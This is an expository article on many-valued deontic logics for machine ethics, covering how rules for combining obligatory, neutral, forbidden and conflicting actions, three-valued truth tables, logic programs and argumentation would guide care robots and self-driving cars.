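With this apparent slip, the printed axioms imply that no action is forbidden or obligatory. Suppose an action α is forbidden. Its omission ᾱ is then obligatory, and another axiom implies that the combination of an obligatory and a forbidden action is conflicting, so C(α ⊓ ᾱ) holds. By axiom 30, either α or ᾱ must already be conflicting, or α must be obligatory. Other axioms rule out all three possibilities, because conflicting actions are neither obligatory nor forbidden, and no action is both obligatory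 and forbidden. So no action can be forbidden. Since an action is obligatory only if its omission is forbidden, no action can be obligatory either.

Glavaničová and Pascucci (2020), in *A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts*, note that the axiom is invalid and that Glavaničová showed how to correct it in a 2017 review of the volume by Roy and colleagues. The correction, which they describe as easy, adds the missing case, F(α) ∧ O(β), to the alternatives on the right. This makes the axiom true for every pair of values. The completeness proof needs the axiom only to show that two actions with the value n combine into another with the value n, and the longer version is still enough for this. The tables were correct, but a machine programmed with the axioms as printed would have had no duties.

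### Leaving the combined value open

All three rules give every conflict between a duty and a prohibition the same result. In *Doing the right things*, Kulicki and Trypuz also consider a system that leaves the result open. They use nondeterministic matrices, a technique from Arnon Avron and Iddo Lev, in which an entry may list several possible values. Here o ⊓ f can be o, n or f, and the other entries for ⊓ match Fisher's. Each complete assignment of values to actions uses one of the listed values, and a formula is valid only if it is true under every such assignment.

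Neither F(α) → F(α ⊓ β) nor O(α) → O(α ⊓ β) is valid in this system, because combining an obligatory action with a forbidden one may yield either an obligatory or a forbidden action. Combining two permitted actions still yields a permitted one, since the result is undetermined only if one of the actions is forbidden.

The table leaves the combination of o and f open because the result depends on how good the good part is and how bad the bad part is. The table matches the addition of two numbers when we know only whether each is positive (o), zero (n) or negative (f). A positive number plus zero is positive, and the sum of two negative numbers is negative, but a positive number plus a negative one could be any of the three. For instance, if reporting a missed dose of insulin scores +3 and breaking the patient's confidence scores −1, reporting is o overall. If the patient has only missed a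 vitamin tablet, the scores might be +1 and −1, and reporting is n.

The argument against three values applies only to a table in which every duty exactly cancels every prohibition. In this system, two duties with a value of +1 each and a prohibition with a value of −1 add up to +1 in any order, so the argument does not apply.

However, the formal definition doesn't require the picks to be based on scores. It allows a separate pick for each expression, so α ⊓ β could be obligatory while β ⊓ α is forbidden, even though both describe the same act. A designer would have to add a condition to exclude this. The definition doesn't supply the scores either. For o ⊓ f, the table lists all three values (obligatory, neutral and forbidden), so it doesn't settle whether a robot should report the dose. The table is mainly useful for separating the cases that need further judgment from those that don't.

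Kulicki and Trypuz treat choices similarly. A free choice can take the value of any of its options, so if posting a letter is obligatory and burning it is forbidden, "posting or burning the letter" is either obligatory or forbidden. They add that one could also allow it to be neutral.

### Ranking the sources of norms

Glavaničová and Pascucci object to treating conflicts as neutral. In their example, Richard is free to walk through the centre of Bayreuth today or not. On another day, he has promised friends to be in the centre at three o'clock and a supervisor to be at the university at the same time. If conflicts are neutral, being in the centre is neutral in both cases, but something has gone wrong only in the second, and only the second gives Richard a reason to act differently in future. Similarly, an engineer whose car software produces incompatible instructions for the same scenario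 should first report the inconsistency, even without knowing how to resolve it.

They therefore keep the four values and the table for ⊓, but change what is true of an action with the value c.

| Value of α | Kulicki and Trypuz | Glavaničová and Pascucci |
|---|---|---|
| o | obligatory, permitted | obligatory, permitted |
| n | neutral, permitted | neutral, permitted |
| f | forbidden | forbidden |
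| c | neutral, permitted | obligatory and forbidden, not permitted |

Axiom D fails in this system, since a conflicting action is obligatory without being permitted. In SDL, every verdict follows from a conflict. That doesn't happen here because "α is obligatory" and "ᾱ is obligatory" are independent, so both can be true without contradiction. Giving up D also allows the system to accept the characteristic axioms of both the pessimistic and optimistic systems, so that a combination of actions is forbidden if any part is forbidden and obligatory if any part is obligatory.

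The disagreement about c is partly about terminology. What Kulicki and Trypuz call obligatory, Glavaničová and Pascucci would call obligatory and not forbidden, so a program could store one value and report it in either vocabulary. But the choice matters if the robot performs only permitted actions. When the patient asks it to keep a missed dose private, Kulicki and Trypuz's system permits it either to tell the nurse or to stay silent, while Glavaničová and Pascucci's permits neither, leaving it with no option, as under the pessimistic rule.

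Glavaničová and Pascucci more or less accept this. They say the neutral view can work well for guiding agents in conflicts that can't be resolved, and for avoiding blaming them, while their own view is better for evaluating a situation and improving the norms. If that is right, a designer might use their reading to test a robot's norms before it enters anyone's home, but would need something else to guide its decisions there.

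#### Conflicts within and between sources

The other change is to record each norm's source. An action has a value relative to a source, so burying Polyneices can be forbidden under the law of the city and obligatory under the law of the gods. This distinguishes two kinds of conflict. If a single source both requires and forbids an action, nobody can comply with it, and someone has to revise the source or add a rule for its internal conflicts. If two sources disagree, an agent can comply with either one but needs a preference between them.

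When one source is preferred to another, the merged value is the value in the preferred source. When two sources are not comparable, the system pools their demands, as in the four-valued table. Glavaničová and Pascucci call their view realistic because it resolves the conflicts that a ranking can resolve and leaves the others visible. If the two laws in Antigone's case are not comparable, burying Polyneices has the value c. If divine law is preferred, burying him has the value o and not burying him has the value f, which resolves the dilemma. Glavaničová and Pascucci prove that their axioms are sound and complete for these tables, again by the method that Kulicki used for K1.

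Because the system handles sources separately, ⊓ no longer has to merge codes. Glavaničová and Pascucci think Kulicki and Trypuz's reading of it is too narrow, since one can also combine descriptions from a single source. They take α ⊓ β to mean that actions of both types are performed. This broader reading brings back the problem of the two medicines.

#### When the preferred source is neutral

Surprisingly, the rule for ranked sources lets a preferred code's neutral value override another code's prohibition, even though nothing opposes the prohibition. Suppose the robot follows a hospital code and a household code, and the hospital code is preferred. The household code forbids recording visitors. The hospital code is neutral about recording because nobody at the hospital considered the question. The merged value is the hospital's n (neutral), so the robot may record visitors.

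The ranking alone causes this. If the two codes were not comparable, merging n and f would give f. Duties disappear in the same way. If the household code requires the robot to lock the door at night and the higher-ranked hospital code has no rule about doors, the merged code does not require the robot to lock it. When all the sources are ranked from first to last, only the top one has any effect.

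The result is defensible if n means that the preferred source has expressly permitted the action. If a hospital had considered recording and allowed it, the hospital might well be entitled to override a family's rule against it. But n can also represent a gap, and the table doesn't distinguish strong permission from weak. Kulicki and Trypuz mention but leave open the related question of how to judge an action that one system explicitly permits and another forbids.

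A fairly simple repair for gaps is to use the ranking only when the sources conflict. The merged value of two ranked sources is then the preferred source's value, or the other source's value if the preferred source's is n. This seems closer to the purpose of the ranking, which Glavaničová and Pascucci introduced to resolve conflicts. Someone would still have to mark express permissions separately so that they could override a prohibition.

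Merging three or more sources causes a further difficulty. Suppose the hospital code requires an action, the household code forbids it, and the manufacturer's code is neutral. The hospital code ranks above the household code, and the manufacturer's code is not comparable with either. If we merge the hospital and household codes first, the result is o, and it stays o when we add the manufacturer's code. If we merge the household and manufacturer's codes first, the result is f, which we then have to merge with the hospital code. But the ranking is defined only for individual sources. If we treat the hospital code and the combination as not comparable, the final value is c. The order of merging matters again, which is the fault that led Kulicki and Trypuz to add a fourth value.

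Extending the ranking so that the hospital code is preferred to any combination that includes the household code can make the result depend on the order of merging. If the manufacturer's code also forbids the action, merging the hospital and household codes first gives o, and adding the manufacturer's prohibition then gives c. Merging the household and manufacturer's codes first gives f, which the hospital code overrides to give o. It seems better not to merge ranked codes in pairs. For each action, the robot can first discard the value from any code that ranks below another code with a duty or prohibition on that action, and then pool the remaining values in one step.

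## Logics in which "this is forbidden" can itself be undecided

Kalinowski, Fisher and their successors gave extra values to actions. In other logics, a sentence such as "recording this visitor is forbidden" can itself be undecided, for instance when the care robot doesn't know whether the visitor has consented.

Hazen (2017), in *K3, Ł3, LP, RM3, A3, FDE, M*, explains that some theorists give undecided sentences a third truth value, while others say they have no truth value. In either case, a programmer needs a way to evaluate compound sentences that have an undecided part.

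### The Kleene and Łukasiewicz tables

Suppose the robot's code has two prohibitions. Rule 1 forbids recording visitors who have not consented, and rule 2 forbids recording in the bathroom. A visitor whose consent is unknown walks into the bathroom. "Rule 1 forbids recording" is undecided, and "rule 2 forbids recording" is true. The robot has to combine these values with "or" to find out whether at least one rule forbids recording.

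The American logician Stephen Kleene gave two sets of truth tables, now called strong and weak, for logics with a third value, "undecided". In both, "not" swaps true and false and leaves undecided unchanged.

| Values of *p* and *q* | *p* or *q*, strong | *p* or *q*, weak | *p* and *q*, strong | *p* and *q*, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | true | true | true | true |
| true, undecided | true | undecided | undecided | undecided |
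| true, false | true | true | false | false |
| undecided, undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| undecided, false | undecided | undecided | false | undecided |
| false, false | false | false | false | false |

In the strong tables, a compound statement has a definite value whenever its definite parts are enough to determine it. Rule 2 forbids recording, which makes "rule 1 or rule 2 forbids recording" true, so the robot refuses to record. In the weak tables, one undecided part makes the whole compound undecided, so the robot cannot conclude that "rule 1 or rule 2 forbids recording" is true, even though rule 2 does forbid it.

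The difference makes more sense given what the third value was for. According to *A Logical 3-valued Semantics for Nondeterministic Choice* (2026), Kleene used it for computations with an undetermined outcome, whereas in Dmitry Bochvar's logic, which has the weak tables, it means "meaningless". One might well call the whole compound meaningless if rule 1 contained an undefined word, but rule 1 is clear and the robot only lacks a fact. *From Knowledge to Conjectures* (2025) recommends weak Kleene logic for claims that are not yet determined, but the strong tables seem better for checking prohibitions, since they match every definite answer the weak tables give and add others.

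A third logic, by the computer scientist John McCarthy, describes programs that evaluate conditions in order and may hit an error, so the order of the rules can change the verdict. If the robot checks rule 2 first, it finds a prohibition and can stop. If it checks rule 1 first, the missing consent record may cause an error that keeps it from reaching rule 2.

Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic has the same tables as strong Kleene for "not", "and" and "or", but a different one for "if". The Kleene logics treat "if *p* then *q*" as "not *p*, or *q*".

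| *p* | *q* | If *p* then *q*, strong Kleene | Weak Kleene | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| true | false | false | false | false |
| undecided | true | true | undecided | true |
| undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | true |
| undecided | false | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| false | true | true | true | true |
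| false | undecided | true | undecided | true |
| false | false | true | true | true |

Strong Kleene logic and Łukasiewicz's logic differ only on conditionals whose two parts are both undecided. Łukasiewicz's logic counts these as true, so "if recording is forbidden, then recording is forbidden" is true even when the robot knows nothing about consent. In both Kleene logics, the sentence is undecided in that case.

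### "Forbidden or not forbidden"

None of these logics guarantees that recording is either forbidden or not forbidden, even though one of the two should be true, since the visitor has either consented or not. If "recording is forbidden" is undecided, so is its negation, and "undecided or undecided" is undecided in all the tables. Axiom D is not guaranteed either, because "reporting the dose is not both obligatory and forbidden" is undecided if "reporting the dose is obligatory" and "reporting the dose is forbidden" are both undecided.

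This can affect what the robot does. Suppose it must display a camera notice if recording is forbidden, and must also display one if recording is not forbidden. In two-valued logic, it follows that the robot must display the notice. When "recording is forbidden" is undecided, the result depends on the table for "if":

- In Łukasiewicz's logic, both rules can be true while "the robot must display the notice" is undecided, so the conclusion doesn't follow.
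- In weak Kleene logic, neither rule can be true, because each has an undecided part.
- In strong Kleene logic, the rules are both true only if the robot must display the notice. A robot that accepts the rules can therefore still draw the conclusion.

Supervaluation, a method the philosopher Bas van Fraassen introduced in the 1960s, keeps all the laws of two-valued logic. We assign true or false to the undecided sentences in every possible way. A compound sentence is true if it is true under every assignment, false if it is false under every assignment, and undecided otherwise. "Recording is forbidden or not forbidden" is then true, because one half is true however we settle the question of consent.

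We can also exclude any way of settling the undecided statements that breaks a law we want to keep, such as axiom D, under which no act is both obligatory and forbidden. If reporting the dose is definitely obligatory, none of the remaining ways makes it forbidden, so "reporting the dose is forbidden" is false rather than undecided.

The drawback is that no truth table can calculate the value of a compound sentence from the values of its parts. "Recording is forbidden or not forbidden" joins two undecided sentences and is true. "Recording is forbidden or playing music is forbidden" may also join two undecided sentences, but it is undecided when some settling makes both false. Von Wright faced the same obstacle with pairs of optional acts. A program that tries every settling has to check about a thousand for ten independent open questions and about a million for twenty.

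A supervaluation can also make an "or" statement true when neither half is true. Suppose the designers agree to forbid the robot from recording in one of two rooms but haven't chosen which. "Recording in the kitchen is forbidden or recording in the hall is forbidden" is then true, although each half is undecided. The robot can infer that recording in both rooms would break a rule, but not which room to avoid.

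### Three-valued modal logics

SDL evaluates obligations across possible worlds. *On Three-Valued Modal Logics* (Wang, Song and Tojo, 2022) presents a three-valued system with a deontic case, but its third value does not mean that a sentence is undecided in one of those worlds.

Wang and colleagues' models consist of a set of worlds, a relation that links each world to its successors, and a valuation that gives every basic sentence the value T, U or F in every world. Within a world, compound sentences follow the weak Kleene tables. They give the values a deontic meaning by asking two yes-or-no questions about an action A and reducing the four pairs of answers to three values.

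| Is the agent obligated to do A? | Is the agent allowed to do A? | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | T | must do A |
| no | yes | F | may do A or not |
| yes or no | no | U | must not do A |

U therefore means "forbidden", and nothing is undecided. Under the pessimistic rule, an action that is both obligatory and forbidden also gets U, as when a soldier kills an enemy in battle.

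Wang and colleagues read □A as "keep doing A at all future times", so the modal operator □ is not an obligation operator either. □A is T if A is T in every successor world, U if A is U in at least one, and F otherwise. Suppose the robot must remind the patient about a pill at every future time except one, when the patient is asleep and reminders are forbidden. "Always remind the patient" is then U, so the robot must not do that. If reminders were merely optional at that time, the value would be F.

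Wang and colleagues prove that their rules of inference are sound and strongly complete, meaning that a conclusion is derivable from a set of premises exactly when it has the value T wherever all the premises do. They also point out that no sentence of weak Kleene logic is true under every valuation, so the interesting results are about what follows from given premises.

The theorems hold for the tables, but the deontic reading doesn't fit them well. Negation swaps T and F and leaves U unchanged. If the robot is free to play a song or not (F), then "not playing the song" is T, so the robot must not play it. If it must not reveal the patient's illness (U), then "not revealing the illness" is also U, so it must not keep quiet either. Kalinowski's table gives the sensible answers in both cases. The deontic reading works at best for sentences without "not", although Wang and colleagues think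 it fits the tables quite properly.

*Modal Logic With Non-deterministic Semantics* (2018) uses six truth values, again none of which means "undecided", and proves that the resulting deontic semantics is sound and complete. Each value combines a class (obligatory, optional or forbidden) with whether the sentence is in fact true, so one of them represents a duty that somebody has failed to fulfil. Some table entries list more than one possible value. For example, if *p* is optional and true and *q* is optional and false, "if *p* then *q*" is false, but it may be either obligatory or optional.

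#### Ignorance as an excuse

*Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo, 2025) uses a modal logic with a third value for something unsettled, though its subject is blame. It builds on an example by the philosopher Rik Peels, in which a father gives his daughter a piece of chocolate that a stranger has poisoned. If the father had no reason to suspect this, he is blameless. If he had heard on the news that somebody was poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood, he is partly to blame, even though he didn't know that this piece was poisoned.

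In Kubyshkina and colleagues' logic, an agent is excusably ignorant of a truth if it is true in none of the other worlds the agent considers possible. With only two truth values, it would have to be false in all those worlds, so the agent would have to disbelieve it. The third value allows it to be neither true nor false there, which represents an agent who has never thought about it. The sentence "the agent is excusably ignorant of this" is always true or false. Kubyshkina and colleagues prove the logic sound and complete.

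They don't discuss robots, but the example suggests a problem for a machine that labels prohibitions "undecided". If a robot has computed that "recording this visitor is forbidden" is undecided, the possibility that recording is forbidden has already come up. A robot that records anyway is more like the father who had heard the news than the one who suspected nothing.

#### Other recent deontic logics

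Some other deontic logics handle unsettled cases without a third truth value. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) is two-valued and separates the conditional norms a designer writes from the unconditional duties that follow when the norms' conditions hold. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) allows a formula to be not explicitly required, permitted or prohibited, which describes a gap in the norms. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) represents norms as global constraints on a program.

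### "Undefined" in logic programs

A third value can also arise from the way rules refer to one another. Consider a program with two rules about recording a visitor:

- Recording is forbidden if it is not permitted.
- Recording is permitted if it is not forbidden.

In a logic program, "not permitted" means roughly that the program cannot establish that recording is permitted. A designer can fill gaps in a code with either of two opposite default rules. One makes recording forbidden if it is not permitted, and the other makes it permitted if it is not forbidden. A designer who adopts both by mistake creates a loop, in which each conclusion depends on the program failing to establish the other.

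Well-founded semantics, a standard way of interpreting logic programs, makes both "forbidden" and "permitted" undefined here. It alternates between working out which sentences are possible and which are certain, starting with none certain. Since neither sentence has been established at the start, both rules apply and both sentences are possible. A sentence becomes certain only if a rule supports it even when everything possible is treated as true. Under that assumption, neither "not permitted" nor "not forbidden" holds, so neither rule applies and nothing becomes certain. Repeating the steps changes nothing, so both sentences remain possible but not certain, and are therefore undefined.

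A new fact can break the loop. Suppose we add the rule that recording is permitted if the visitor has consented, and the fact that this visitor has. "Permitted" is now certain, so "forbidden" is no longer possible and becomes false.

If the program has no rules about recording, however, it can establish neither sentence, and both are false. A robot that checks only for prohibitions would then record the visitor. The designer can therefore use "undefined" to detect circular rules, but not missing ones.

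Answer set programming, a rival method, gives the looping program two solutions, one in which recording is forbidden and one in which it is permitted. A program may have several such solutions or none (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020, *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*).

In *The Potential of Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality*, Saptawijaya and Pereira use a loop of this kind to generate the options in a moral dilemma. For each possible decision, one rule adopts it unless the program rejects it, and another rejects it unless the program adopts it. The program then removes solutions that violate a moral principle, such as the rule against harming someone as an intended means to a greater good, and ranks the rest by preference. The loop represents a choice the machine has yet to make, and Saptawijaya and Pereira don't treat it as a moral status between permitted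 and forbidden.

*Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, by Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, handles uncertainty by adding probabilities. In one example, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people who may help one another off the track. Each person gets help with probability 0.6. A person who gets help still dies with probability 0.4, and a person who gets none is certain to die. Each person therefore dies with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and all five die with probability 0.64⁵, or about 0.11. The program needs no third truth value, because the uncertainty is about which outcome will occur, and in every outcome each person either lives or dies.

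### "Undecided" in formal argumentation

Formal argumentation represents a dispute as a graph in which some arguments attack others. One common method, which *Measuring Inconsistency in Argument Graphs* (2017) attributes to Caminada and Gabbay, labels every argument "in", "out" or "undecided". An argument is in if all its attackers are out, and out if at least one attacker is in. Otherwise it is undecided. Several labellings may satisfy these conditions, and the grounded labelling is the most cautious, with the fewest arguments in. If "recording is forbidden" and "recording is permitted" attack each other and have no other attackers, both are undecided in the grounded labelling, which is the same result as the loop in the logic program.

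*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) applies argumentation to a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. The parents' norms imply that the house should alert them but not the police. The manufacturer's norms protect customers' privacy, and the law's norms imply that the house should alert the police. The teenager suggests that the marijuana might be medicinal, but an observation defeats this argument. The grounded labelling would label the observation "in" and all the arguments for and against alerting the police "undecided".

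Liao and colleagues avoid this outcome by using preferred extensions, which contain as many arguments as possible without conflict. There are two here, one for alerting the police and one against. To choose between them, the house ranks the values behind the arguments, with legality at the top. One way of comparing sets of values favours alerting the police, but another leaves the two extensions tied. The undecided label plays no moral role, since the ranking is supposed to remove the disagreement.

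The label "undecided" doesn't by itself determine what to do. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020) describes two legal cases in which all the disputed arguments are undecided. In one, a patient was harmed, and it is unclear whether the doctor followed the guidelines. In the other, a woman intentionally shot a robber, and it is unclear whether the robber was threatening her. The law holds the doctor liable but acquits the woman, because the doctor has the burden of showing that there was no negligence, whereas the prosecution must show that there was no self-defence.

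Calegari and Sartor therefore add a second stage that relabels undecided arguments according to who bears the burden. A designer could similarly place the burden on the claim that a visitor has consented, so that the robot treats recording as forbidden when consent is in doubt.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) in effect requires a prohibition to be established before an action can count as violating it. The thesis describes a learning agent with an advisor that checks whether each action has violated a norm. The norm is treated as an argument, and models of the stakeholders supply reasons for and against applying it. For instance, a ban on stopping on the road may have an exception for taxis. If the norm is undecided, the advisor consults a ranking of the stakeholders. If it is still undecided, the advisor rejects the norm and reports no violation,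 so the unresolved case does not discourage the agent from repeating the action.

Alcaraz also uses three truth values, with strong Kleene tables for "not" and "or". A second kind of negation, also written "not", is meant to be true when the system cannot establish a sentence, but its formal definition makes it true only when the sentence is undefined, and not when the sentence is false. This appears to be a slip, and the definition should make the negation true in both cases. Suppose stopping is forbidden unless the system can establish that the car is a taxi. If "this car is a taxi" is false, the definition makes "the system cannot establish that this car is a taxi" false as well, so the ban does not apply to an ordinary car.

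AJAR, an earlier system that Alcaraz helped develop, scores actions on moral values such as environmental sustainability. The suggested score is the share of accepted arguments that favour the action, or ½ if no arguments are accepted on either side. An action with one accepted argument for it and one against it also scores ½. The middle score can therefore mean either that there are no accepted arguments or that they are evenly balanced, much as "neutral" covered both gaps and conflicts in the logics of action.

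### Lokhorst's robot that tests logics

With so many logics available, one might want the machine to help choose between them. Lokhorst (2011) sketches such a robot in *Computational Meta-Ethics*. It has seven modules for different logics, a deontic module, and a module called Meta that evaluates the results. The deontic module contains the principles of the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally, who published the first system of deontic logic in 1926. These principles stay fixed while the robot changes the logic that governs words such as "if" and "not".

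Meta tests each combination against four formulas. It accepts a logic only if the first three are not derivable and the fourth is:

- T1: A → OA. Whatever is the case is obligatory.
- T2: OA → A. Whatever is obligatory is the case.
- T3: O(A ∨ B) → (OA ∨ OB). If one of two things is obligatory, at least one of them is obligatory by itself.
- D: OA → ¬O¬A. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

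T1 and T2 would make "obligatory" mean the same as "true", so the robot could never recognize a broken rule. T3 describes the fault in Fisher's table for choice, which couldn't represent a duty to either phone or send a message.

For each formula, one program searches for a proof while another searches for a counterexample. Lokhorst reports the following results.

| Logic | T1 | T2 | T3 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
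| S°T (strict implication) | derivable | derivable | derivable | derivable |
| Łukasiewicz, infinitely many values | derivable | derivable | derivable | derivable |
| H (intuitionistic) | derivable | no | no | derivable |
| R (relevance logic) | no | no | no | no |
| RM | no | no | derivable | no |
| RM3 (three values) | no | derivable | derivable | derivable |
| KR | no | no | no | derivable |

Only KR passes. It is a relevance logic, which requires the two halves of a conditional to be connected. Both many-valued logics fail. The computer took several hours to prove T1 and T2 in Łukasiewicz's infinite-valued logic, and the derivations were about a hundred lines long.

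The same failure occurs in Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic. Lokhorst explains that every theorem of the infinite-valued system is also a theorem of the finite-valued ones, so adding Mally's principles to the three-valued system yields the same unwanted formulas. But this only counts against combining these logics with Mally's principles. A different deontic module might give better results, and Lokhorst calls the design a proof of concept.

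The outcome also depends on which tests the robot applies. Lokhorst suggests that one could reject logics that derive obligations from plain facts. Of the seven, only R avoids this, but R fails to derive D, so adding this test would lead the robot to reject all seven.

Meta can fail to reach a result for R and KR. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary formula is derivable in these logics, so both searches might run forever. Lokhorst notes that this would be fatal for a robot on a battlefield or in a hospital, although it didn't happen with these four formulas. The robot could stop after a time limit, but that wouldn't establish whether the logic was acceptable.

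## The Deontic Machine for self-driving cars

Kulicki and Trypuz later applied their logics to self-driving cars in *Judging Actions on the Basis of Prima Facie Duties* (2019), where they propose a formal model called a "Deontic Machine" to support the cars' moral decisions. It combines a multivalued deontic logic with the British philosopher W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which are duties that hold unless something outweighs them.

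Kulicki and Trypuz want to use these tools either to control a car's behaviour or to assess it. Control is more ambitious, because a car heading for a pedestrian has to choose an action, and their 2016 rules only assessed what Antigone had already done.

### Describing a driving situation

*Towards a Formal Ethics for Autonomous Cars* (Kulicki, Trypuz and Musielewicz, 2018) laid the groundwork a year earlier. According to Samantha McDonald's slides summarizing the paper, it starts from the worry that autonomous cars are black boxes, meaning that people can see whether they work but not how they make decisions. US federal policy warns that a car's programming may contain a decision rule with serious ethical consequences even if nobody intended one.

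The paper argues that a car can be a "player" with duties to others, such as giving way to a pedestrian at a crossing. It then describes the car's situation using ontologies, which are structured vocabularies that a computer can reason with. These cover the surroundings (roads, places and objects), the types of car and their equipment, and the available actions, which range from turning left to "social" actions such as saving the driver.

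Rules link these descriptions to behaviour. When a collision warning comes on, the right response depends on where the car is:

- Before an intersection, it gives way or moves forward according to the right-of-way rules.
- At an intersection, it stops and gives way.
- On a two-way lane, it moves to the left and gives way to oncoming cars.

The last rule presumably comes from a country that drives on the left. All three use SWRL, a rule language for ontologies, which cannot withdraw a conclusion when a more important rule applies. If one rule requires the car to stop and another requires it to keep moving, both conclusions stand. The paper includes a dilemma with no safe option, but doesn't rank the car's priorities. It concludes that the task needs more powerful logical tools and lists the basic requirements for them. McDonald found the vocabulary well described but borrowed from others,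 and thought the paper glossed over the new ethical content.

### Ross's prima facie duties

Ross set out the theory in *The Right and the Good* (1930). The duties include keeping promises, repairing wrongs, helping others and not harming them, and none of them is absolute. In Ross's example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose may break the promise to help the victims of an accident. The promise still carries some moral weight, and the person should try to make it up to the friend.

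Ross's theory fits Kulicki and Trypuz's aggregation operator well. For Ross, an act is prima facie right or wrong because of one of its features, whereas its final status depends on all of them. Swerving across a solid line to avoid a child is prima facie wrong because it breaks traffic law and prima facie right because it prevents an injury. The act can therefore have a value for each duty, and a table can combine these values.

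But Ross also held that the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over wrongness among all the acts available. Finding it requires weighing the duties and comparing the options, and the 2016 tables do neither. They also lose some of what Ross wanted to keep. A final o or f does not show that another duty was overridden, and a final c shows that duties conflict but not which one prevails.

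*William David Ross's prima facie duties vis-à-vis Ronald Dworkin's principles of law* (2025) finds a similar conflict between legal principles in hard cases. Dworkin contrasted such principles, which have weight, with rules, which either apply or don't. Many traffic regulations look more like rules, so a designer who treats them as prima facie duties has to decide how much weight to give each one.

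### A child in the road

Glavaničová and Pascucci report that the 2019 paper discusses at length the conflicts that self-driving cars face, within the same logical framework as Antigone's dilemma. An invented example can show how that framework reaches a verdict on a situation.

A child runs in front of a car that can't stop in time. The car has one passenger, the oncoming lane is empty, and a concrete barrier stands beside the road. Braking in its lane will injure the child, steering into the barrier will injure the passenger, and crossing into the oncoming lane will injure nobody.

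Suppose the car has three duties: to avoid injuring people outside, to avoid injuring its passenger, and to obey the lane markings. As with Antigone, an option gets o under a duty if it complies and f if it doesn't. Suppose also that the line between the lanes is broken, so the car is free to cross it or not, and every option gets n under the third duty. The last three columns show the result under each combination rule from the 2016 volume edited by Roy and colleagues.

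| Option (broken line) | Child | Passenger | Marking | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Four-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | f | o | n | f | o | c |
| Cross the line | o | o | n | o | o | o |
| Hit the barrier | o | f | n | f | o | c |

Under the pessimistic rule, crossing the line is the only option that isn't forbidden, so the car crosses. Under the optimistic rule, all three options are obligatory, and the car has no reason to avoid the child. The four-valued system favours crossing, provided the car prefers an obligatory option to a conflicting one. If the car checks only whether an option is permitted, it may also brake and hit the child, because Kulicki and Trypuz count conflicting actions as permitted.

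Now suppose the line is solid, so crossing it is forbidden.

| Option (solid line) | Child | Passenger | Marking | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Four-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | f | o | o | f | o | c |
| Cross the line | o | o | f | f | o | c |
| Hit the barrier | o | f | o | f | o | c |

Each option now breaks one duty and fulfils two, so all three tie whichever rule the car uses. This is the wrong result, since hardly anyone would hesitate to cross a line into an empty lane to save a child. Adding more duties wouldn't break the tie, because the tables don't count them.

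### What the Prolog program can show

Glavaničová and Pascucci note that the 2019 paper provides an implementation in Prolog, a programming language in which one writes facts and rules and then asks the computer what follows from them. The tables are easy to express in Prolog because each entry can be a fact, such as "o combined with f gives f", and a short rule can combine a list of values of any length. A three-valued table needs nine facts and the four-valued table needs sixteen. Switching from the pessimistic rule to the optimistic one requires changing only the two facts that combine o with f, one for each order.

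A program of this kind can show that a computer can calculate the verdicts, but not that a car would behave well on the road. The abstract of the 2019 paper presents a formal model and mentions no trial in a vehicle or simulator.

Much of the difficulty comes before the calculation. In the example, the software has to detect the child and predict that braking won't be enough. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which models rules from the UK Highway Code for human and autonomous drivers, assumes that the sensor readings are correct. Even with perfect sensors, predictions are uncertain. If braking has a 10% chance of injuring the child, the designer has to give it a single letter under the duty not to injure people. The tables don't set the level of risk at which an o should become an f.

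### Who assigns the values

Kulicki and Trypuz's earlier paper, *A Norm-Giver Meets Deontic Action Logic* (2011), gives an account of where such values come from. A norm-giver first lists what an agent can do in particular situations and then gives each action a deontic status. For a car with three options and three duties, each situation needs nine letters. Just ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the line is solid, produce 1,024 situations, so the norm-giver would have to assign 9,216 letters. A designer would therefore need general rules for assigning the letters.

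These rules can matter more than the choice of table. The example assigned o to every option that complied with a duty. But the duty to spare the child doesn't require the car to cross the line, since hitting the barrier would spare the child too. We could instead reserve o for an option that is the only way to comply, and use n when there are several ways. Then no option in the example is o under any duty. With a broken line, crossing is n overall and the other two options are f. With a solid line, all three are f.

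All three combination rules now agree, because no option has both an o and an f. Even under the optimistic rule, the car saves the child when the line is broken. Antigone's case doesn't help to choose between the two ways of assigning letters, because she has only two options and so only one way to comply with each law.

Someone also has to decide which duties the car has and how to rank them. Kulicki and Trypuz's references suggest two candidates, the manufacturer and the user. They cite a 2016 news report that self-driving Mercedes cars would put their occupants' safety before that of pedestrians, and a proposal for an "ethical knob" that would let users adjust the car's ethical settings.

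Poland's National Science Centre (NCN) published a description of Kulicki's research project, in which the researchers don't claim to have the only right answer to a choice between passengers and pedestrians. They want designers to state the hierarchy of values they impose on their vehicles, so that owners, other road users and the general public can accept or reject it. The group planned to include researchers from Poland, Germany, the UK and China, because both attitudes and laws would need some international harmonization.

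### Duties of different weight

A hierarchy would solve the problem of the solid line. If both duties to avoid injury rank above the duty to obey lane markings, the car can compare the options on those two duties first. Crossing the line fulfils both, while each alternative breaks one, so crossing is the best option.

A strict ranking can also require bad decisions. If sparing pedestrians always ranks above sparing passengers, the car must let its passenger die to save a pedestrian from a bruise. To avoid this sort of problem in medical ethics, Susan and Michael Anderson, whose pill robot also draws on Ross, scored how far each action satisfied or violated each duty, from +2 to −2. They had a program learn a decision principle from cases that ethicists had judged. Such scores can reflect the difference between a bruise and a death, but someone still has to supply them.

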